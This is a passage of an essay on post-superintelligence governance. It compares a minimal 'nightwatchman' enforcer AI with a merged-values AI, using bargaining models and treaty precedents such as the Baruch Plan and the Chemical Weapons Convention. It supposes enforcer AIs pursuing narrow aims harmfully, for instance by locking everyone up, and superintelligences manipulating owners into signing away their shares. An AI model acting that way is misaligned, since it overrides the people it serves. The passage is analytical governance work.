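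*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes a reply expressing doubt that any finite list of prohibitions could ensure humanity's survival. The worry is understandable, because people writing a list today can't foresee every weapon a superintelligence might invent. But Dalrymple's hypothesis is more modest than it may look. *Safety First* describes him as optimistic about finding conditions that keep people safe for a few weeks until they have a better solution, and warns that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The nightwatchman might have to serve for 150 billion years, so even if Dalrymple is right, his hypothesis gives little support to such an enforcer.

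### Why a short list does not make a simple machine

Giving an enforcer a short list of aims saves its builders very little of the work of making it capable. Similarly, the rule for winning at chess fits in one sentence, but a machine needs far more than that sentence to beat every opponent. To prevent attacks by other superintelligences, an enforcer has to understand their weapons, predict their plans and notice when they are lying. It needs nearly all the abilities of an AI that runs the whole universe according to a merged target.

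A short list can also be dangerous in a very capable machine. An enforcer whose only aim was to prevent attacks could lock everyone in separate rooms. A clause against violating boundaries would rule that out, but the enforcer might instead discourage people from having children, since fewer people means fewer violations. The builders therefore need a clause that limits the enforcer's own conduct, such as a duty to interfere as little as possible. To decide whether a curfew interferes less than a search of every home, the enforcer would have to know how much people value sleep, privacy and freedom of movement.

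The short list still has one large advantage, which is that most omissions do less damage because the enforcer leaves most choices to others. If the builders of a thin target forget music, people can go on playing it in their own shares, whereas an AI with a merged target that omits music may turn every concert hall into something it values more. This advantage disappears if the enforcer has a reason to interfere, for instance because concert halls are good places to hide weapons. It also doesn't help when the missing item is a prohibition that someone's life depends on. A thin target is therefore probably easier to write down than a merged one, but an enforcer strong enough to uphold it is not much easier to build or test.

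The table lists the clauses that these cases would add to the original three, with a rough judgement of how contested each would be.

| Clause | Case that forces it | Who would object | How contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on industrial strength, with inspections | A cargo laser that can burn cities | Fast-growing blocs and people who value privacy | Moderately |
| No disasters or pollution that spread | False vacuum decay, carbon emissions | Those who want to run risky experiments | Little in principle, more over the limit |
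| No torture or slavery | A septillion captive minds | Owners who think software cannot feel, and people who want animals included | Highly |
| A right to leave that covers every copy | A daughter who rejects her parents' faith | Communities that depend on keeping their members | Moderately |
| Rules on raising children | A child who does not know that leaving is possible | Religious and traditional communities | Very highly |
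| Taxes on some people who leave | Parents who move once their children have finished school | People who fled a community that oppressed them | Highly |
| No larger share for making copies | One person who becomes 10 billion | Those who want equal shares for everyone, including copies | Moderately |
| No extortion | A threat to mistreat animals | Anyone whose ordinary way of life others hate | Very highly |
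| No transfer of shares | Owners whom a superintelligence persuades to sign | People who want to trade | Moderately |
| No manipulative persuasion | Owners who keep their share but use it as A wants | Missionaries, advertisers and political campaigners | Very highly |
| As little interference as possible by the enforcer | An enforcer that locks everyone up to prevent attacks | Hardly anyone | Little in principle, more over what counts as interference |

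## Whether a thin target is easier to agree on than a merged one

The enforcer's list has grown longer and more contentious, but A and B might still agree on it more easily than on a full set of values for the whole universe. "Easier" could mean that they have fewer points to settle, that each side loses less by conceding a point, or that neither has much reason to break the deal later. A thin target might be easier in one of these senses and harder in another.

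### The same rules for different reasons

The political philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He expected the disagreement to last, because a state could end it only by oppression. But he thought citizens could reach an overlapping consensus, in which people with opposing doctrines support the same principles of justice for their own reasons. In his example, one group supports basic liberties because its faith teaches toleration, and another because it follows a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. A third group relies on no wider doctrine and thinks these liberties normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

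A and B could support a ban on attacks for different reasons. A might believe that God forbids murder, while B wants to avoid the waste of war, and the enforcer would do the same thing in either case. They couldn't agree on a merged target this way, because someone who wants to please God and someone who wants to avoid waste would fill an empty galaxy very differently.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which is closer to a truce. Two rival states may keep a treaty because neither would gain by breaking it, but each is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls's test is whether each side would keep supporting the rules if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed it, because both thought a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy and so could tolerate each other only while neither was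 able to win.

By this test, A's reason for the ban is more stable than B's. If B became strong enough to take A's half with very little waste, it would lose its reason to keep the peace. Rawls suspected that utilitarians might also fail the test, because they could conclude that suppressing some people's liberties increases total welfare. A bloc that wants as many happy minds as possible could similarly conclude that taking its neighbour's galaxies would allow more such minds to exist.

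A shared enforcer makes a truce more useful than Rawls thought. Once nobody can defeat the enforcer, a party that changes its mind can't break the truce, so the parties' reasons for agreeing have to hold only until the enforcer is running. But those reasons may need to hold again whenever the parties amend the rules.

Rawls's argument also relies on a shared political tradition, which A and B may lack. He was writing about democracies whose citizens have one, and he drew his principles from it. He agreed with Kant that a world state would be either oppressive or torn by civil wars. He also warned that an agreement on principles is worthless unless people agree on how to weigh evidence about whether anyone has broken them. If A and B each trust only their own satellites, a common ban on arms build-ups won't settle many disputes between them.

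In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how judges often reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. Similarly, people can support a law that protects endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. Sunstein was more interested in this kind of agreement than in the kind Rawls mostly hoped for, in which people who disagree about particular cases agree on abstract principles.

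One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. They couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no evidence about how small changes in a sentence affect crime rates. So they gave up on theory and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein describes the general method of moving to something more specific when people disagree about an abstraction. If A and B can't define an arms build-up, they can try to agree on how many large lasers each may own. But they can't copy the commission's solution, because they have no record of past practice in dividing galaxies.

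Agreements can also be incomplete in a less helpful way, when people agree on a word but not on what it covers. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about whether abortion is murder. American legislators have told agencies to make regulations "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving others to decide what that requires. A clause against torture would be quick to sign if it left "torture" undefined, but the enforcer would then have to settle the hard cases, and at least one side might be appalled by the result. A thin target is therefore easier to settle only if it still has fewer points to agree on after the definitions are included.

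The losing side also gives up less under a narrow ruling. Sunstein writes that the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", since nobody has rejected their deepest beliefs and they may win next time. B can lose an argument about how many lasers it can have and still live as it likes, but if it loses one about what makes life worth living, a superintelligence with a merged target may apply the answer in every galaxy. However, the courts Sunstein describes can reconsider their mistakes, and he valued narrow agreements partly because they leave room for moral views to change. That advantage would be lost if nobody could amend the enforcer's rules.

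People may also find it easier to agree on what to prevent than on what to aim for. *Carving up the future* suggests that nearly everyone would already rule out immortal sadistic dictators and would object to forcing people to live forever, though it notes that some of its examples may be less universal than they look. This favours a thin target, which consists mostly of prohibitions, but the case of captives inside a share shows that prohibitions can be controversial too.

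### Whether better advice would bring agreement

A merged target would be easy to accept if superintelligent advisers eventually led everyone to the same values, as many people hope. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that such advisers would resolve many disputes but are unlikely to bring full agreement. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better forecasts could settle that.

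People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present similarity is weak evidence of where their views would end up. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after each walks ten metres, but probably not after each walks a hundred miles. Technology would let people's views move much further, because they could alter their own minds and choose among advisers with different outlooks. Politicians today tend to pick advisers who already share their views, and want help acting on those views rather than changing them.

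They might also refuse to follow the advice. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after a million years of reflection you would give the money to strangers instead. Forethought doubts that most people in that position would give the money away.

The essay argues that full agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may seem so alien that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions may reach different conclusions. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure could differ slightly on which experiences are best, or on what kind of mind produces them most efficiently, and each think the other's ideal galaxy almost worthless.

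This seems like a convincing argument against waiting for everyone to agree. It doesn't show that a merged target is impossible, because A and B could combine values they still disagree about. They would then have to decide how much weight to give each side's values.

### Who gets how much

A partition leads to a very similar argument about the size of the shares. The critic of *AI 2040* who worried about tradable galaxies also objected that, in the scenario's epilogue, people's wealth when advanced AI arrives would determine who owns most of space. The scenario would reserve a tenth of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically, but the critic thought most people would try to get rich rather than be good and hope for a prize. One reader replied that redistribution may become more popular, since nobody could say that inequality rewards hard work once AI does all the work.

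Suppose bloc A has 20 per cent of the world's people, 60 per cent of its wealth and a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of all resources. Both blocs value twice the resources twice as much.

| Rule for dividing 100 units | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| The same for each bloc | 50 | 50 |
| The same for each person | 20 | 80 |
| In proportion to wealth | 60 | 40 |
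| The least each bloc would accept instead of war | 63 | 27 |

Any division that gives A between 63 and 73 units keeps the peace, but none of the three principles produces such a division. A and B could still settle on 68 without agreeing that it is fair, much as the Sentencing Commission settled on numbers it had no theory for. This works only if they agree on each side's odds of winning a conflict. If B thinks the odds are even, it will insist on at least 45 units while A still insists on at least 63, for a total of 108 when only 100 exist. Improving their forecasts might therefore help more than refining their principles of fairness.

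A merged target doesn't avoid the problem. Say a superintelligence maximises

*w* × (A's satisfaction) + (1 − *w*) × (B's satisfaction),

where *w* is the weight on A's values. Each unit of resources adds *w* to the total if it goes to A's favourite use and 1 − *w* if it goes to B's. If the two blocs want entirely different things, the superintelligence will therefore give everything to the one with the larger weight. B gets 49 units from a 49 per cent share but nothing at all from a 49 per cent weight. A small concession is much more dangerous for B in the merged target.

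The parties could have the superintelligence maximise the product of their satisfaction instead of a weighted sum, which would give each side half. But when they have nothing in common, this amounts to partitioning the resources and is more complicated to explain.

The argument over percentages matters less if the parties want different kinds of resources. In an example from Forethought, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority. The majority's share would be less than a millionth of the reachable stars, yet each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

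Parties with similar values can have more trouble agreeing than parties with different ones. Suppose Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie may have more to gain by bargaining with Claudia than with Bob, because a temple can stand in a protected forest but can't be shared by two gods who each demand exclusive worship.

Timing also affects the bargain. Forethought points out that people whose ordinary wants are met may turn to aims that have no limit and become harder to satisfy, which is a reason to bargain early. *Carving up the future* warns against bargaining too early, citing Spain and Portugal's division of the Americas in 1494, before either had a map of them. A and B could reduce this risk by fixing their shares early but leaving out any rules that depend on knowing what the shares contain.

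### What separate shares can waste

Even a fair partition can leave both sides worse off than a merged target would, because neither has enough reason to spend resources on things that both value. Suppose resources total 1 and A and B each own half. Each values its own favourite use at 1 per unit and doesn't care about the other's favourite. But both value some common good, such as a civilisation of happy people in an otherwise empty galaxy, at 0.7 per unit, whoever provides it.

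| | B funds the common good | B funds its own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| A funds the common good | 0.70 each | 0.35 for A, 0.85 for B |
| A funds its own favourite | 0.85 for A, 0.35 for B | 0.50 each |

Whatever B does, A gets 0.15 more by funding its own favourite than by funding the common good, and B has the same incentive. So each funds its own favourite and gets 0.5, when both could have had 0.7 by funding the common good. A superintelligence that gave their values equal weight would have put everything into the common good, since each unit spent on it is worth 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 to the two together. A partition without joint action therefore leaves each side 0.2 worse off.

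A common good like this also makes a merged target much less risky for B. The superintelligence in the previous example will choose the common good for any weight on A's values between 0.3 and 0.7, so A and B don't need to set the weight precisely. If the weight falls outside that range, one side still loses everything.

But the partition can match this result if the enforcer upholds contracts. A and B can each agree to fund the common good as long as the other does. Neither can then take the 0.85, so both prefer 0.7 to 0.5, and they get what the merged target would have given them. The enforcer doesn't need to value the common good. It only has to check that both sides are funding it, which may be difficult if the good is something like happiness. Adding a clause about contracts to the list of aims therefore removes the loss from keeping the list thin.

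This is a moral trade in which both sides give up something only they want for something everyone wants. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) argues that the gains can be enormous when many people take part. It uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want to exist for moral reasons. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the common good, so if they act separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of the common good instead of one galaxy of their own simulations, which makes everyone a thousand times better off.

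In general, if *N* equal holders value the common good at *m* per unit, each gets 1/*N* by acting separately and *m* by acting together. Joint funding is better for everyone when

*m* > 1/*N*.

With two blocs, *m* has to be above 0.5, but with a million holders it only has to be above one in a million. This is an argument for dividing the universe among many people with different values instead of between two governments, because goods that no pair would fund become worth funding. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who would ruin everyone else's share, so the enforcer would have to be correspondingly more reliable.

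Contracts also become harder to arrange as the number of holders grows. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, and each of 1,000 people has a 99.9 per cent chance of signing, there is only about a 37 per cent chance that all of them do. With a million people there is practically none. If the contract instead takes effect once 90 per cent have signed, each person can keep their own resources and hope that enough others sign. Forethought modelled contracts like this and found that they usually fail in populations of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are extremely large. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the common good, so that nobody would expect them to contribute.

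Forethought considers giving the nightwatchman a power to tax, which would solve this problem but make the target considerably thicker. A and B could instead tax their own citizens and sign a single contract with each other. This would recover the gains from goods that both governments value, but not from goods that only a scattered minority in each bloc cares about.

Contracts don't always lead people to fund what everyone values. In Forethought's example, a nationalist cares a hundred times more about the nation than about the good of everyone, and so gains ten times as much from working with a billion compatriots as from working with all ten billion people in the world. Some groups might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively. Others might not respond to the gains from contracts. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to charity, however much good it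 does. Similarly, a group that always spends a tenth of its resources on common goods won't spend more when a contract doubles what each unit achieves.

The example also depends on a common good being worth as much as 0.7. If *m* were 0.4, both the partition and an equally weighted merged target would give each side at most 0.5, so A and B would lose nothing by keeping the target thin.

### When a bloc hates what its neighbour does

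So far A hasn't cared how B uses its half, but many people do care what others do, even far away. They may be horrified by cruelty to animals, or by the worship of a false god. A rule that lets each side do as it likes protects the thing they most want to stop, though it seems neutral to someone who doesn't care what happens across the border. Under a merged target, their objection would at least count.

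Suppose that A values every unit B spends on B's favourite use at −*h*. The larger *h* is, the more A hates it. If the partition holds and nobody signs a contract, A gets

0.5 − 0.5*h*.

If A fights, it wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a tenth of the resources. The winner spends the rest on its own favourite use, so fighting is worth

0.9 × [*p* − (1 − *p*)*h*].

For odds between about 44 and 56 per cent, A prefers war when

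*h* > (0.5 − 0.9*p*) / (0.9*p* − 0.4).

| A's chance of winning | A prefers to fight for everything if *h* is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 52% | 0.47 |
| 55% | 0.05 |

At even odds, A fights only if it hates B's use of a unit of resources more than it likes its own. A would then prefer an empty universe to a divided one, and war appeals to it partly because war destroys resources. A slight advantage makes A much less tolerant. With a 55 per cent chance of winning, it will fight even if it dislikes B's use only about a twentieth as much as it likes its own. Above about 56 per cent, it fights even if it doesn't mind what B does. Below about 44 per cent, A won't fight however much it hates B's use, because B would probably win and devote nine tenths of the resources to that use instead of half.

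Contracts greatly change this result. Under a contract in which both sides fund the common good, A gets 0.7 and B does nothing that A hates. War is never worth more than 0.9*p*, so A prefers the contract whenever its chance of winning is below about 78 per cent. Hatred now makes war less attractive, because A has more to lose if B wins. For example, if *h* is 0.5 and A has a 55 per cent chance of winning, A gets 0.25 from the bare partition, about 0.29 from war and 0.7 from the contract.

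They can do something similar without a common good. Suppose each side has a second choice that it values at 0.9 per unit and the other side doesn't mind. If both switch to it, each gets 0.45, which is still much better for A than war. B would need a reason to switch, such as an equally strong dislike of A's favourite use or a payment from A. The enforcer would also have to stop B from adopting hateful habits just to be paid to drop them.

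A and B cannot make such a contract if what A hates is essential to B. Sixteenth-century Catholics could not have paid Protestants to adopt a religion that was 90 per cent as good. Under a thin target, A would then have to give up a great deal, and may agree only because it would probably lose a war. A merged target is no easier to agree on, because B is unlikely to accept a formula that counts A's hatred against B's faith.

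### Which deal the parties would keep

A party may sign a deal and later want to break it. Suppose A and B are equally strong when they sign a treaty and neither minds what the other does, but A's chance of winning a war later rises. Under a thin deal, A wants to break the treaty once that chance passes about 56 per cent. Adding a contract to fund the common good raises the threshold to about 78 per cent, so a thin deal with a few joint projects is safer than one kept as thin as possible.

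An advantage of a merged target is that neither bloc has an economy with which to build an army once a superintelligence uses all resources according to one set of values. A partition leaves A with half the universe and the means to grow stronger for millions of years, so the enforcer must keep resisting A for as long as A might want more.

But A and B are more likely to sabotage a merged target before it takes effect, because each would be handing over everything it has and would lose far more from an omission in the formula than from one in a thin target. A thin target therefore seems easier to agree on, though a merged one may be easier to keep. That difference matters little if the enforcer is unbeatable and trustworthy, but if the enforcer is only slightly stronger than A, A's later reasons to break the deal become very important.

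### Peace first and values later

The parties may not have to choose permanently between a thin target and a merged one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021) that people should keep their struggle for power from distorting how they decide what they want. Competition pushes them to adopt whatever ideas help them win and to rely on whichever AI is ready first. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as war, since growth could give one side an advantage later.

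Christiano would prefer to let the competition continue without affecting how people think. Each person's AI would earn money, fight if necessary and keep its owner safe. The owners could spend years or centuries working out what they value, then tell their AIs how to use the resources they had gained. A comment on the essay describes the typical case as secure property rights with a high quality of life for everyone. A partition with a shared enforcer would provide those property rights, and A and B could negotiate a merged target later if they still wanted one.

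The best argument for starting with a thin target seems to be that it lets the parties put off questions they don't yet know how to answer. But Christiano lists several things that could disrupt this plan.

Persuasion is one problem. People need to talk to each other to think well, but anyone they talk to may be trying to manipulate them. If A expects B to become more persuasive, A has reason to enhance its own minds quickly or hand its decisions to an AI it doesn't fully trust, which brings back the race. A and B could instead think separately, perhaps for a very long time, but they would then learn little from each other, and each might return suspecting that the other had become hostile.

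Power may also shift before A and B reach an agreement. While neither knows who will be stronger, both have reason to promise to treat the loser well. If they talk slowly and the economy grows quickly, they will find out who is stronger before they agree, and the stronger side will no longer need the promise. Christiano suggests that they could quickly sign a minimal agreement to divide resources later on the terms they would have accepted before knowing who was stronger. A victorious A could also simulate a world in which B had won, to find out how generous B would have been. If the simulation is good enough, A can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation run by B, so it has a selfish reason to be generous. Both ideas assume that the winner still wants to honour the arrangement, or that an enforcer makes it do so.

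Security might also make people's thinking worse. Now, a community with absurd beliefs tends to lose influence to communities that understand the world better. If an enforcer guarantees that community's galaxies, the community can stay wrong for ever and use them for things nobody really likes. The discussion of Christiano's essay includes a hopeful view, in which competition weeds out a few people who go astray, and a bleaker one, in which nearly everyone would go astray without competition. The commenter who describes secure property rights sees little evidence that permanent decline of this kind would be widespread. Christiano favours the plan on balance but would like to keep some harmless competition, such as between states trying to be good places to live.

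The more A and B divide at the start, the less they can decide later. If they divide everything permanently, they can pursue common aims only through contracts that every necessary party will sign, and a community that has gone astray may refuse. If they divide 1 per cent and leave the rest for a later agreement, better ideas could still shape most of the universe. But the two blocs could then compete for the remaining 99 per cent, and the enforcer would have to keep both of them out of it while they think.

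## What past attempts at minimal agreement show

Governments with opposed values have tried several times to agree on a short list of rules and on who would enforce them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a model treaty, warns that precedent shows that a plan is feasible, but not that it will work. The cases below are therefore better evidence about what A and B might sign than about whether their agreement would keep the peace.

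### An authority that would own the uranium

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control the technology. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
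- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the authority's plants or other property, or those it had licensed
- deliberately obstructing the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

This target specifies very little. It doesn't mention communism, capitalism or religion, and three of its five clauses exist mainly to protect the enforcer.

The enforcer would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, managed every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and licensed and inspected all other atomic work. Only the enforcer would have been allowed to do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to lead the world in atomic knowledge to recognise misuse. He also expected new discoveries to move the line between dangerous and harmless work, so somebody would have to keep redrawing it.

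Baruch took much of this from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee had finished in March. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the report's starting point was that inspections alone could not control atomic energy. If governments could run dangerous plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. Letting only the authority run them would avoid this problem, because any other dangerous plant would be a violation. A and B could likewise let only the enforcer operate giant lasers, but the enforcer would then run a large part of their economies.

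The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants across many countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, none would gain a large advantage.

Baruch's most controversial addition was to remove the veto over punishment for atomic violations. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto sanctions. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

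### Agreement on the ban, but not on who controls punishment

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with the ban. According to a secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), governments would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons and to destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would consider policing and sanctions. Zaidi and Dafoe add that each country's own laws would set the penalties, and that the veto would apply to all atomic matters.

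| Question | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Should a treaty ban atomic weapons? | Yes | Yes |
| Should violators face punishment? | Yes | Yes |
| Should an international body manage dangerous plants? | Yes | No |
| When should the United States give up its bombs? | Once controls are working | Before controls are complete |
| Can a permanent member veto punishment? | No | Yes |

The Commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) described the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report instead of adopting the plan.

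In a February speech printed in the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko made the same distinction between the rules and their enforcement. He said that nobody on the Commission had really objected to banning atomic weapons, and that he had heard nobody object to punishing violators. The dispute was about whether the Council would decide on sanctions under its usual rules, which required the five permanent members to agree. He accepted that inspectors could make some of their decisions by majority vote.

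Gromyko's distrust of majorities was understandable. He told the Council in March that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the control body, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947). Only Poland had joined the Soviet Union in abstaining in the Commission's vote.

A and B would face the same choice. If each has a veto, the enforcer can never act against either of them. If a majority decides, the enforcer will serve whichever bloc has more allies. With an artificial enforcer, the blocs could instead fix the rules in advance and let nobody vote on individual cases. They would then have to agree on who builds the enforcer and who checks its aims, which could be just as hard.

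### Whether the veto was the real obstacle

Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless. The only serious punishment for a great power would have been war, and other countries could go to war whether or not the offender vetoed a resolution. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said this publicly in September 1946. His argument wouldn't apply to an enforcer with its own overwhelming force, because a veto could stop the enforcer from acting. So a veto could matter far more to A and B than it did in 1946.

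Other obstacles made the plan's failure very likely. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. In November 1946, after the Americans criticised the Soviet proposals for lacking international inspection, Stalin approved adding it, but this doesn't show that he wanted an agreement. Many American leaders wanted to keep their bombs too, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

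A government gives up nothing by endorsing a ban it expects never to take effect. If it plans to break a rule, it may vote for the rule and object only to the enforcer. This weakens the most obvious lesson of the Baruch Plan, that a narrow aim is easy to share.

But an honest government could also have objected to this enforcer. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and thorium, while the United States kept its bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its resources and of its scientific progress, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. The survey could also have helped the United States choose targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have satisfied the Americans without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. So A can't conclude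 that B intends to cheat just because B objects to inspections.

Some Americans wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept it or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. This is a version of Hanson's fear that building an enforcer could start a war. In Powell's model, the United States was also in a dangerous position because it was about to lose its nuclear monopoly. It didn't attack, partly because its public was tired of war. It also had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so it may not have been able to win quickly.

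A and B can still take some encouragement from the episode. The country with the monopoly made a powerful international enforcer its official policy, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the shock of the new weapon and partly to the recent war. A government ahead in AI might make a similar offer after a frightening accident.

The comparison with nuclear weapons may be too optimistic for another reason. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If superintelligence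 gives A a decisive advantage, A and B may never be vulnerable to each other in this way. They would need to agree before the advantage appears, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do.

### A ban on aggression without an army

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, a rule very close to the first item on the enforcer's list. Nearly every country has accepted it, including countries that share almost no other political beliefs.

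The Charter also provided for an enforcer. Under Article 43, members undertook to supply armed forces to the Security Council through special agreements, and a committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff would direct them (United Nations, *The Security Council*). Some people had wanted more. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), American international lawyers in 1944 discussed a force that could strike immediately wherever aggression threatened, but enthusiasm for a truly international force faded within months.

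No country ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. One dispute was about how much each permanent member should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions, while the other four were willing to let one country supply more ships or aircraft and another more soldiers.

This problem would be even harder if the two blocs had very unequal strengths. Suppose A can supply 90 units of force and B can supply 10. If each contributed 10, the enforcer would have 20 units and could not restrain A's remaining 80. If both contributed everything, 90 of the enforcer's 100 units would come from A, and B would again have to rely on A's own forces to restrain A. This problem might be easier to solve with a jointly built AI than it was with soldiers, who had homes and careers in the countries that sent them.

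The UN Security Council has no army of its own, so it has relied on members willing to fight. It supported the defence of South Korea in 1950, when the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and so could not use the veto. In 1990 it authorised members to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and no permanent member voted against. But in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

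Russia also claimed to be acting in self-defence, which the Charter allows, so it did not have to argue that aggression is acceptable. The ban has probably made governments more careful about how they justify wars, and it may have discouraged some conquests, but governments that accept its wording still disagree about whether a particular war violates it.

### Agreeing on rights without agreeing on reasons

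The Universal Declaration of Human Rights covers far more than a ban on aggression would. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The 48 countries included Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and secular societies, though much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, described how this kind of agreement was possible when he introduced a collection of essays on human rights for UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency. At a UNESCO meeting in France, someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. This is close to what Rawls later called an overlapping consensus, though Maritain was describing UNESCO's discussions, not the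 negotiations between governments. He expected people who accepted the same list to disagree about which rights matter most and how far each may limit the others.

The abstentions show that even an unenforced list can include rights some governments won't accept. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, which raises much the same problem as a right to leave a community. South Africa, whose government had begun to build apartheid, could hardly accept equal rights regardless of race. The other six abstainers were the Soviet Union and other communist states. The Soviet delegation complained, among other things, that the text gave too little weight to national sovereignty.

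These governments could abstain, and the others could vote in favour, at little risk because the Declaration was not a binding treaty. Governments took another 18 years to agree on two binding covenants based on it, and those took effect only in 1976. Even then, the committees that monitor the covenants could criticise a government but not force it to change. A government that votes for a right to leave may expect to decide for itself what the right requires. It would have to take the wording much more seriously if an unbeatable enforcer were going to apply it. A vote like the one in 1948 therefore probably makes it look easier than it would be for A and B to agree on rules for life inside their shares.

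### Inspectors without police

In his February 1947 speech, Gromyko cited the ban on poison gas as a precedent for banning the atomic bomb. That ban covered the use of gas in war and had no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also forbids countries to make or keep chemical weapons, and it created an organisation in The Hague to check that they comply. Its 193 members include all five permanent members of the Security Council. In July 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

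The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves the veto problem that divided Baruch and Gromyko. Any member can ask for a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. A permanent member of the Security Council, by contrast, can block a punishment with its own vote alone.

This was a major concession by governments, but no member asked for such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Potential accusers may have feared that inspectors would arrive too late and appear to clear the suspect, or that the suspect would demand an inspection in return. A power that is strong on paper may have little effect if someone has to take a political risk to use it. An automatic enforcer would avoid this problem, but it would also remove a chance for people to stop a mistaken accusation.

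Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used chlorine and sarin after it joined. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in 2017. The following year, members of the convention voted by 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

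Members could get around the veto to establish who was guilty, but they had no shared force to punish Syria. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets in 2018 without the Security Council's permission. Stronger countries are safer from this kind of punishment. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury that year, the organisation confirmed which chemical it was, Russia denied responsibility, and Britain's allies expelled Russian diplomats.

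Chlorine raises the same difficulty as the cargo laser. Countries need it to purify water, so the convention allows them to make it and forbids them to use it as a weapon. This rule works reasonably well for judging an attack afterwards, but B might not survive the first attack.

The success in destroying declared stocks may not carry over to superintelligence either. By the 1990s, most large armies had better weapons and little need for gas, so they lost little by giving it up, whereas A and B would be giving up the means to dominate each other.

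### What people in sixty societies praise

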